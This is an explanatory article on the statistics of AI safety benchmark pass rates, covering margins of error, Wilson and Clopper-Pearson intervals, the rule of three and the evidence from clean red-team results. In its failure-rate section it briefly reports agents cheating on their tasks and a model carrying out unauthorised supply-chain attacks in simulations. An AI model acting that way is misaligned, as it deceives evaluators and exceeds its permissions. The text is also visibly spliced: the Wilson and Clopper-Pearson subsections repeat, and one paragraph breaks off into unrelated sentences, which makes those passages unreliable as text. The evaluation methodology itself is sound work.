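# When a two-point margin on a safety benchmark is noise: confidence intervals and sample sizes for the pass rates of AI models

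## What is a pass rate, and why does it have a margin of error?

A safety benchmark is a set of test cases, or items, for an AI model and a rule for judging whether the model handled each one acceptably. An item may be a single prompt, a long conversation or a task for an agent (a model that acts through software tools). A model's pass rate is the share of items it handles acceptably. Developers publish pass rates when they release a model, and testers use them to rank models, often when the rates differ by one or two percentage points.

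Suppose that model A passes 460 of the 500 items in a benchmark and model B passes 450. A's pass rate is 92% and B's is 90%, a difference of ten items. If the benchmark had contained 500 other items of the same kind, A might have passed 454 and B 457, and B would have ranked higher. A margin of error measures how much a pass rate can vary because of chance in which items were chosen.

Gaps of this size appear in real results. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model scored 94.67% on a test of harmful requests, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%.

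### What counts as a pass

In the most familiar kind of safety test, a model passes an item by not helping with a harmful request. HarmBench has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) judges each reply safe or unsafe, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. SORRY-Bench has 450 unsafe requests, and human annotators label the replies, according to the lab's *SORRY-Bench* page. Anthropic counts a reply as harmless if it does not facilitate the requested harm, so a model can pass by steering the conversation somewhere safe. A model can also lose points despite refusing, as Fable 5.1 did when it declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail.

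A model that refused every request would get full marks on tests that count refusal as a pass, but it would be useless. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes this point and introduces a safety index that combines the rate of refusing harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. On the harmless requests, answering counts as a pass. In the data behind Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, for example, a refusal scores 1 on toxic prompts and 0 on harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a single set of 450 items that pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that resemble them.

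With agents, the rule for what counts as a pass can change the pass rate by more than any sampling error. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service work in regulated industries, checks whether the agent reached the right outcome and whether it followed the required process. Seven models attempted 120 tasks each, for a total of 840 attempts. The agent reached the right outcome in 582 attempts (69%), but in 466 of those it failed to follow the process. Only 116 attempts (14%) passed on both counts. A margin of error does not account for this 55-point gap, because the two figures measure different things.

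Some tables list failure rates instead of pass rates, so lower is better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security company, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on its task, where a run is one attempt by a model at one item. The figure is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For tests of misuse, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks through a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports failures. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares how often OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised attacks.

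The pass rate is 100% minus the failure rate, so both have the same margin of error in percentage points. A fails 8% of the items and B fails 10%, so one can truthfully write that B failed 25% more often than A. This may sound much more solid than a two-point difference, but it rests on the same ten items.

### From one item to a standard error

Score a single item 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let p be the model's true chance of passing. The average score is then p. The usual measure of how widely scores scatter around their average is the variance, the mean squared distance from it. A pass lies 1 − p above the average and happens with probability p. A fail lies p below the average and happens with probability 1 − p. So:

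variance of one item = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a pass. At p = 0.92, the variance is 0.0736. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1, where the model always fails or always passes.

The variances of n independent items add, so the number of passes has a variance of np(1 − p). The number of passes follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. By chance, a model with a true pass rate of 91% would pass 460 or more of 500 random items about one time in four, and 450 or fewer about as often.

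Dividing the number of passes by n gives the pass rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true p is unknown, so analysts substitute the observed rate. For A, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/500) = 0.0121, or 1.2 percentage points, which is about six items out of 500. For B, it is √(0.90 × 0.10/500) = 0.0134, or 1.3 points.

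With several hundred items and a rate not too close to 0 or 100%, the binomial distribution looks much like the normal bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Hence the standard recipe for a 95% confidence interval:

observed pass rate ± 1.96 × standard error

The number after the ± is the margin of error. It is 2.4 points for A, which gives an interval from 89.6% to 94.4%, and 2.6 points for B, which gives an interval from 87.4% to 92.6%.

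*AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning by AI agents, applies this recipe, called the Wald interval, to 307 items, each scored right or wrong. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tests a defence against harmful conversations, starts from the same binomial model but reports Wilson intervals, a variant that is more reliable for rates near 100%.

The formula p(1 − p) gives the correct variance only when every score is 0 or 1. When a grader gives partial credit, scores fall closer to their average and the formula tends to give too wide a margin. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found this error in the technical report on the Llama 3 models and recommends computing the variance from the scores, which works with or without partial credit. He also asks developers to print the number of items and the standard error next to every score. A ± without a label can be ambiguous, since some tables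 use it for one standard error and others for 1.96 standard errors. For A, the first would be ± 1.2 and the second ± 2.4.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method. If we repeatedly drew 500 fresh items, tested A on each set and computed an interval from each result, the intervals would vary, and close to 95% of them would contain A's true pass rate. Statisticians call that share the method's coverage. Any single interval, such as 89.6% to 94.4%, either contains the true rate or misses it, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

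Saying that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval requires a judgement of how plausible each rate was before the test, which the calculation doesn't include. People often read the interval this way anyway. This does little harm with 500 items and no strong prior opinion, because an interval that took the judgement into account would be nearly the same. The two intervals can differ noticeably if the test has only 20 items or if earlier tests gave good evidence about the rate.

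If an unchanged model is tested again on 500 new items, its second score falls inside the first test's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, so roughly one retest in six lands outside it. Expecting 95% is a more serious mistake. The second score has its own sampling error, which makes the typical gap between the two scores √2 times the error of either.

The interval also leaves out errors that do not come from sampling. If a classifier wrongly fails one good reply in twenty, the measured pass rate will be too low, and the interval does not widen to account for this. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Graders flagged many replies for containing procedural detail, even though the replies actively discouraged drug use. A more lenient rule would have produced a higher pass rate, but the margin of error does not reflect the effect of the grading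 rule.

### How the margin shrinks with more items

Halving the margin takes four times as many items, because n is under a square root. A's margin of 2.4 points at 500 items would fall to 1.2 points at 2,000. The number of items needed for a margin m is 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m². At a pass rate of 92%, a margin of one point takes about 2,830 items, and a margin of half a point takes about 11,310.

Margin of error of a 95% interval, in percentage points:

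| Items | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 90% | Pass rate 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 | ± 5.9 | ± 2.7 |
| 500 | ± 4.4 | ± 2.6 | ± 1.2 |
| 2,000 | ± 2.2 | ± 1.3 | ± 0.6 |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.6 | ± 0.3 |

The top right entry gives an upper limit of 98% plus 2.7 points, or 100.7%, which no pass rate can reach. Other intervals do better for pass rates this close to 100%.

HarmBench, XSTest and SORRY-Bench have 400 to 450 items each, which puts them near the second row. At a pass rate of 90%, their margins are 2.8 to 2.9 points. But the formula uses the number of items behind the particular rate, which can be well below the size of the benchmark. XSTest has 450 items, but *ShallowDefend* uses only 250 of them to measure over-refusal (how often a model turns down harmless prompts), so the margin at 90% grows to 3.7 points. In another of that paper's test suites, one model is scored on 300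 dialogues and the others on 537, so at equal pass rates its margin is a third wider than theirs.

Tests built from whole conversations can have very wide margins. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm, with a margin of 0.34 points. In longer conversations about the same subject, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of them, with a margin of 14 points. For comparison, the formula gives a 95% margin of 14 points for 47 independent conversations at a rate of 60%.

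### Two assumptions behind the formula

The standard error above is correct if the items are "independent and identically distributed", a stock phrase that packs two conditions together.

Items are independent if, once the overall pass rate is known, the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. Independence allowed us to add the variances. Items that share a source may not be independent. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, each of sixteen scenarios supplies ten conversations, and a model that mishandles one of the ten may well mishandle the others.

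Items are identically distributed if each is a random draw from the same pool, even if some are harder than others. Miller splits the score on an item into the model's average score on that item and the random deviation of a single reply from that average. In one of his examples, the chance of passing is spread evenly over the items, from 0 for the hardest to 1 for the easiest. Differences between items then contribute 1/12 to the variance and randomness in the replies contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4, which equals p(1 − p) for a pass rate of 50%. The formula therefore still holds for a mixture of easy and hard items, provided that they were drawn at random.

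The pass rate p depends on the pool of items as well as the model. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, OpenAI presents tests on mental health and emotional reliance that it built around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that passes 92% of items like those could have a much higher pass rate in ordinary use. The mix of items within the pool also matters. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, and most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from one area, illegal substances. With fewer prompts about drugs, the gap would have been smaller.

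The margins of 2.4 and 2.6 points for A and B therefore apply to their pass rates on the larger pool that the 500 items came from. Usually this pool does not exist as a list that anyone could draw from, and Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The formula assumes that the items are a random sample from the pool, but using it does not test whether they are.

A true pass rate of 99% on 500 items gives five expected failures, just enough to meet the weaker rule. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage can still be as low as 87.0% under this rule, however many items there are, and as low as 90.5% under the stricter rule. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage is 93.6% under the weaker rule and 93.8% under the stricter one.

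### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, also uses the bell curve, but it computes the standard error separately for each candidate true rate. Write p̂ for the observed rate, p for a candidate and z for 1.96. The candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within z of the candidate's own standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The two ends of the interval are the values of p for which both sides are equal. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n gives n(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p turns this into a quadratic equation:

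(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

Its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval:

p = [np̂ + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 490 passes out of 500, np̂ is 490 and z² is 3.84, so the limits are (491.92 ± 6.43)/503.84, or 96.4% and 98.9%. The interval reaches 1.6 points below the observed 98% and 0.9 points above it. Its centre, 97.6%, is the pass rate the model would have with 1.92 extra passes and 1.92 extra failures. The interval can't go past 100%, because p(1 − p) is negative when p is above 1.

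The Wald interval sits too high. It includes 99.2%, but if that were the true rate, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the observed 98% would be three standard errors away, which would be very unusual. It also excludes 96.5%, even though an observed 98% would be unremarkable at that true rate, only 1.8 standard errors away.

### Clopper-Pearson, Agresti-Coull and Beta intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It contains every pass rate at which the observed result would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. The lower limit, 96.4%, is the rate at which 490 or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit, 99.0%, is the rate at which 490 or fewer would have that probability.

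This method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but the actual coverage is usually higher, so the intervals are wider than a 95% interval needs to be. In 35 of the scenarios, the user only wants to be heard, and a model fails if it offers solutions. DeepSeek-V3 failed eight of these (22.9%), and the published Wilson interval is 12.1% to 39.0%.

Ariel and Laban advise readers to treat rates from this subgroup as a rough ordering and not as precise figures.

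## Which confidence interval suits a pass rate near 100%?

The Wald interval extends equally far above and below the observed pass rate. This works well enough for model A at 92%, but many safety scores are closer to 100%, which leaves little room above the score and plenty below it. This section's main example is therefore a model that passes 490 of 500 items, or 98%. Its Wald interval runs from 96.8% to 99.2%.

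### How the Wald interval fails

The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so at 100% both the standard error and the width of the interval are zero. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in generated text, gives the example of a 100% rate on 180 items. The Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.9% to 100%.

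With one, two or three failures, the upper end of the Wald interval goes past 100%. This happens whenever the number of failures is below 1.96² (about 3.84) times the pass rate, so a larger benchmark doesn't prevent it. For 497 passes out of 500, the interval runs from 98.7% to 100.1%. Analysts can cut the interval off at 100%, but that doesn't correct the lower end, which is also in the wrong place.

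The more serious problem is coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. For a given true rate, coverage is the total probability of all the failure counts whose intervals contain that rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated it for the Wald interval and found that it varies erratically with the true rate. With 100 items, a nominal 95% interval has a coverage of 95.2% if the true failure rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage drops because six failures, which occur in about 4% of tests at these rates, give an interval that ends at 10.65% and so includes the first rate but not the second.

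Adding items does not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. For a true failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 items and drops to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and falls to 85.2% at 954. The drop at 592 occurs because the interval calculated from one failure is now just too short to include the true rate. A model with a true pass rate of 99.5% has at most one failure in about 20% of 592-item tests. The whole interval then lies above 99.5%, so nearly all of the misses make the model look safer than it is.

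Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least five, or at least ten. A true pass rate of 99% on 500 items just meets the weaker rule, with five expected failures. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage under this rule can be as low as 87.0%, even on very large tests. Under the stricter rule it can be as low as 90.5%. The Wilson interval's lowest coverage is 93.6% under the weaker rule and 93.8% under the stricter one.

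### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, also uses the bell curve, but it computes the standard error separately for each candidate true rate. Write p̂ for the observed rate, p for a candidate and z for 1.96. The candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within z of the candidate's own standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The two ends of the interval are the values of p for which both sides are equal. Squaring both sides and multiplying by n gives n(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p turns this into a quadratic equation:

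(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

Its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval:

p = [np̂ + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For 490 passes out of 500, with z² = 3.84, the Wilson limits are (491.92 ± 6.43)/503.84, or 96.4% and 98.9%. The interval extends 1.6 points below the observed 98% and 0.9 points above it. Its centre, 97.6%, is the pass rate the model would have with 1.92 extra passes and 1.92 extra failures. The interval can't go past 100%, because p(1 − p) is negative when p is greater than 1.

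The Wald interval sits too high. It includes 99.2%, but if that were the true rate, the standard error would be 0.4 points and the observed 98% would be three standard errors away, which would be very unusual. The interval leaves out 96.5%, even though an observed 98% would be unremarkable if that were the true rate, at only 1.8 standard errors away.

### Clopper-Pearson, Agresti-Coull and Beta intervals

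The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It includes every true pass rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of 490 or more passes and at least a 2.5% chance of 490 or fewer. The first condition sets the lower limit, 96.4%, and the second sets the upper limit, 99.0%.

This method guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, but the actual coverage is usually higher, so the intervals are wider on average than they need to be. The excess arises because passes come in whole numbers. With 20 items and a true pass rate of 95%, for example, the chance of 16 or fewer passes is 1.6%, and the chance of 17 or fewer is 7.5%. No cut-off gives exactly 2.5%, so the interval excludes the true rate only when there are 16 or fewer passes. High scores never exclude it, because even a perfect score has a probability of 36%. The coverage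 is therefore 98.4%.

In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed the simpler method of adding two passes and two failures to the data, then using the Wald formula. The general version adds z²/2 of each, which is 1.92 at the 95% level, so the interval has the same centre as Wilson's. It is never narrower than Wilson's, and it can still extend slightly past 100% when there are very few failures. For 490 passes in 500 trials, the interval is 96.3% to 99.0%.

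A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each true rate was before the test. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the plausibility of each rate after the test follows a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, 1 + passes and 1 + failures (here 491 and 11). The middle 95% of this curve runs from 96.4% to 98.9%. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range, which is how people often read ordinary confidence intervals.

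The Clopper-Pearson limits also come from Beta curves. The lower limit is the 2.5% point of the curve with parameters 490 and 11, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of the curve with parameters 491 and 10. The lower limit leaves out the pass that the uniform prior adds, and the upper limit leaves out the added failure, so the interval is slightly wider than the one from the uniform prior.

### Five intervals for the same data

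The table also includes a small subgroup from a published benchmark, in which a model failed 8 of 35 items. The last column gives each method's coverage, calculated from binomial probabilities, for 20 items and a true pass rate of 95%.

| Method | Pass rate, 490 of 500 passed | Failure rate, 8 of 35 failed | Coverage, 20 items, true pass rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 96.8 to 99.2% | 8.9 to 36.8% | 64% |
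| Wilson | 96.4 to 98.9% | 12.1 to 39.0% | 92% |
| Agresti-Coull | 96.3 to 99.0% | 11.8 to 39.3% | 98% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 96.4 to 99.0% | 10.4 to 40.1% | 98% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 96.4 to 98.9% | 12.1 to 39.2% | 92% |

With 500 items, the four alternatives agree to within about 0.1 points at either end, while the Wald interval lies 0.2 to 0.5 points higher. With 20 items, the Wald interval's coverage is very poor. A model with a true pass rate of 95% gets a perfect score in 36% of such tests, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which misses the true rate.

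The 35-item subgroup comes from an advice-giving benchmark in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026), which tested whether 18 models' replies to 230 scenarios served the user's goal. In the subgroup's scenarios, the user only wants to be heard, and a model fails if it offers solutions instead. DeepSeek-V3 failed eight of the 35, or 22.9%, with a published Wilson interval of 12.1% to 39.0%.

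Ariel and Laban advise readers to use the rates from this subgroup to rank models, not as precise figures. Even the ranking is doubtful in places. Llama 3 8B failed 12 of the 35 scenarios, or 34.3%, with an interval from 20.8% to 50.8%. Its rate is 11 points from the other model's, yet each rate lies inside the other model's interval. In another subgroup, GPT-4o failed 2 of 65 scenarios. The published Wilson interval for its failure rate is 0.8% to 10.5%, while the Wald formula would give −1.1% to 7.3%.

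### At least 95%, or about 95%?

Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it at some true rates, while Clopper-Pearson's never does. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless a guarantee of at least 95% coverage is essential. Some statisticians whose comments appeared with the article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta asked how wasteful the guarantee is, and examined two other intervals that keep it but are less conservative than Clopper-Pearson's. With 25 items, these were on average at most 2.5 points longer than the shortest interval the article recommends.

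Brown and colleagues replied that these intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than the recommended ones, which they considered more than negligible. They also argued that approximate coverage is reasonable because most statistical models are only approximately true, though they acknowledged that the binomial model can be very accurate in some settings. On a safety benchmark, the coverage guarantee holds only if the items are independent draws from one pool.

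For a safety claim, the direction of an error matters as well as its frequency. If the binomial model holds, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit exceeds the true pass rate in at most 2.5% of tests. A developer who cites the lower limit as evidence of safety therefore has a reason to accept this method's slightly wider interval.

The Wilson interval also has poor coverage very close to 100%. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops to about 83.8% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18. On 500 items, that is a model that fails about one item in 2,800. It has at least one failure in 16% of tests, and one failure is enough to put the upper limit, 99.96%, just below the true pass rate. Unlike the Wald interval's misses, these make the model look less safe than it is. The article offers a correction that moves the upper limit when there are only a few failures.

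Recommendations differ mainly in taste. For up to 40 items, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval that adds half a pass and half a failure to the observed counts. For more than 40, they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, because all three are then very similar and it is the easiest to explain. However, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found it the widest of the intervals they compared.

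Two recent papers on AI evaluation favour different intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scored the methods on coverage and width together, using simulated pass-or-fail data. Jeffreys and Wilson scored best, and the paper adopts Wilson because that method needs no prior. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) favours Agresti-Coull, whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in the paper's calculations. Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89%, for 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The paper describes every method except Wald as reasonable.

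### Simulated benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true pass rate is known. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve behind the Wald interval.) They drew 100 true rates at random, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). That made 80,000 benchmarks, and they repeated the exercise five times. For each benchmark, they computed each method's interval and checked whether it contained the true rate.

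With 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller benchmarks. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and Beta intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated coverage even on small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either, and describe Clopper-Pearson intervals as too wide in practice.

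The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, including those near 50%, where the Wald interval does fairly well. It does worse near 100%, where safety scores often fall. For a true pass rate of 98% and 100 items, the coverage calculated from binomial probabilities is 87% for Wald and 95% for Wilson.

The design also favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further simulations with other distributions, including one centred on a pass rate of about 83%. In these, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew. Simulations with the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% showed much the same pattern.

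### Does the choice matter with many items?

The methods converge on large benchmarks, which is a common defence of the Wald interval. For 4,900 passes out of 5,000, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by less than 0.05 points. With 500 items and rates near 90%, the difference is still too small to change how anyone would rank A and B. Switching from Wald to Wilson moves A's interval from 89.6–94.4% to 89.3–94.1%, and B's from 87.4–92.6% to 87.1–92.3%.

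Bowyer and colleagues accept that the Wald interval usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but they see nothing to gain by risking it, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks. They also decline to say how many items make the Wald interval safe, because the number depends on the case, and the drop in coverage at 592 items supports them.

At a true pass rate of 98%, 500 items are not quite enough for the 95% Wald interval. Its coverage, calculated from binomial probabilities, is 93%, and it lies entirely above the true rate in 6.5% of tests instead of the intended 2.5%. Wilson's interval has 96% coverage and lies entirely above the true rate in only 1% of tests.

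Even a large benchmark often yields small samples when developers report results by category. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which looks for passes that agents did not earn, notes that the Wald and Wilson intervals are nearly the same for large samples. It uses Wilson's because its groups are fairly small and many of the rates are close to zero. None of the five intervals accounts for families of similar items, which can matter more than the choice of interval.

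### The dispute over priors

Critics of Bayesian intervals object that the result depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone determine the interval, but the Jeffreys prior is also meant to express no opinion, and it gives a different interval. If a model passes 19 of 20 items, the interval is 76.2% to 98.8% with the uniform prior and 78.9% to 99.5% with the Jeffreys prior. If it passes 490 of 500, the intervals are 96.4% to 98.9% and 96.5% to 99.0%, and their endpoints differ by only about 0.1 points.

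Both priors are symmetric around 50%, so they pull a high score down. Malay Ghosh, who also commented on the 2001 article, suggested that any symmetric Beta prior would do well because this pull gives the interval a better centre. For a safety test, the uniform prior is also rather pessimistic, since it gives a 50% chance that the model fails more than half of the items.

An analyst with earlier evidence can build it into an informative prior. Suppose the previous version of the model passed 90 of 100 similar items, and the analyst counts those results as if they belonged to the new version. If the new version then passes 19 of 20, the interval runs from about 84% to 95%, less than half as wide as with the uniform prior. This interval depends on the assumption that the two versions behave alike. If the new version is much safer or much less safe, the 100 old results will still outweigh the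 20 new ones. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that informative priors can give tighter intervals, but warn that the necessary knowledge is usually missing or unreliable and that an arbitrary choice of prior would bias the result.

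## What does a test with no failures show?

A model that fails one item in 1,000 on average has a 61% chance of passing all 500 items of a benchmark. A test with no failures therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound depends only on the number of items.

### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of passing all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which it falls to exactly 5%:

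(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 items, the bound is 0.597%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, or 0.6% for 500 items. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Even for 20 items, the rule gives 15%, close to the exact value of 13.9%.

The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, at 0.7%.

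Surgeons often reported complication rates of zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, interpret the rule to mean that after no events among n patients, three events among another n would be quite possible. With a uniform prior, a model that has just passed 500 items has about a 50% chance of passing another 500 without a failure, and about a one in eight chance of failing three or more of them.

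The choice of prior matters much more here than it did for 490 passes out of 500. After 500 passes out of 500, the Bayesian 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.60% with the uniform prior and 0.38% with the Jeffreys prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that analysts should use what they already know. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which an established contrast agent for X-rays causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior with its mean at the old agent's risk lowers this to 0.11%, which would make the new agent look safer than the old one. But the data contribute very little to that conclusion, because the prior already gave the new agent roughly a 90% chance of being safer, and the old agent would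 cause no serious reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time.

### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes every item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this the false-certification probability. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing them all, and a model with a failure rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance.

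If a model's true failure rate is p, a benchmark needs at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) items to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. That is 299 items for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. HarmBench has 400 items, which is enough for a rate of 1% but far too few for 0.1%.

These figures assume a single test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe the protection software for a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted to show that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands, which at 99% confidence required 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed, engineers would fix the fault and test again. One proposal was to repeat the same test from the start. Littlewood and Wright point out that under this rule a system would eventually pass by luck, even if nobody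 fixed anything.

The same problem arises when an AI developer patches a model after each failed test and reports only the final result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing 500 fresh items without a failure. If the patches achieve nothing, it has a 40% chance of at least one such result in ten tests. Littlewood and Wright propose counting earlier failures when setting the length of the next test. In their Bayesian version, a failure on the 1,000th demand raises the number of failure-free demands required next from 4,602 to 5,635.

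### Zero failures against five

Suppose one model fails none of 500 items and another fails five, giving pass rates of 100% and 99%. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both models had the same true pass rate.

There are 1,000 results in all, five of them failures. If the models have the same true failure rate, and the results are independent, the failures are equally likely to be any five of the 1,000. The chance that all five belong to the second model is:

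(500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496)/(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) = 0.031

A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all five failures are the first model's. This doubles the probability to 0.062, which is above the 5% level. With six failures, the one-sided probability is multiplied by another 495/995, which lowers it to 0.0154. The two-sided probability is then 0.031, so a result of zero failures against six is significant at the 5% level.

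Each factor is close to one half, so the p-value is almost the same as the probability that five or six coin tosses all land the same way. The number of items hardly matters. With 5,000 items per model, zero failures against five would still give a p-value of 0.062, although the pass rates would differ by only a tenth of a point. A larger benchmark helps because it usually produces more failures.

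### How much evidence is a clean result?

Kaur's paper, published in July 2026, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. It compares two hypotheses: that the model's failure rate is at some elevated level, or that it is at an acceptable level, which Kaur usually sets at half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by the chance under the second:

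likelihood ratio = [(1 − elevated rate)/(1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520 items, compared with 77.1% for a model with a rate of 0.05%. The ratio of these chances is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a 44% probability after seeing no failures. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

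Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The clean result provides less than 0.4 bits in the first case and 3.8 bits in the second. At an elevated rate of 1 in 100,000, it provides only 0.004 bits, because almost any model would pass.

The most that a single result can shift the odds on a fixed budget is what Kaur calls the evidential ceiling. Reading the formula in reverse gives the number of items that each claim takes:

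| Claim after a clean result | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

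How much a test with no failures must lower the odds that a model is unsafe before deployment is justified depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the result has to lower them by a factor of 100.

Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the practical limit for a benchmark. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000, 100,000 trials without a failure would cut the odds that a model has that rate by less than half. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

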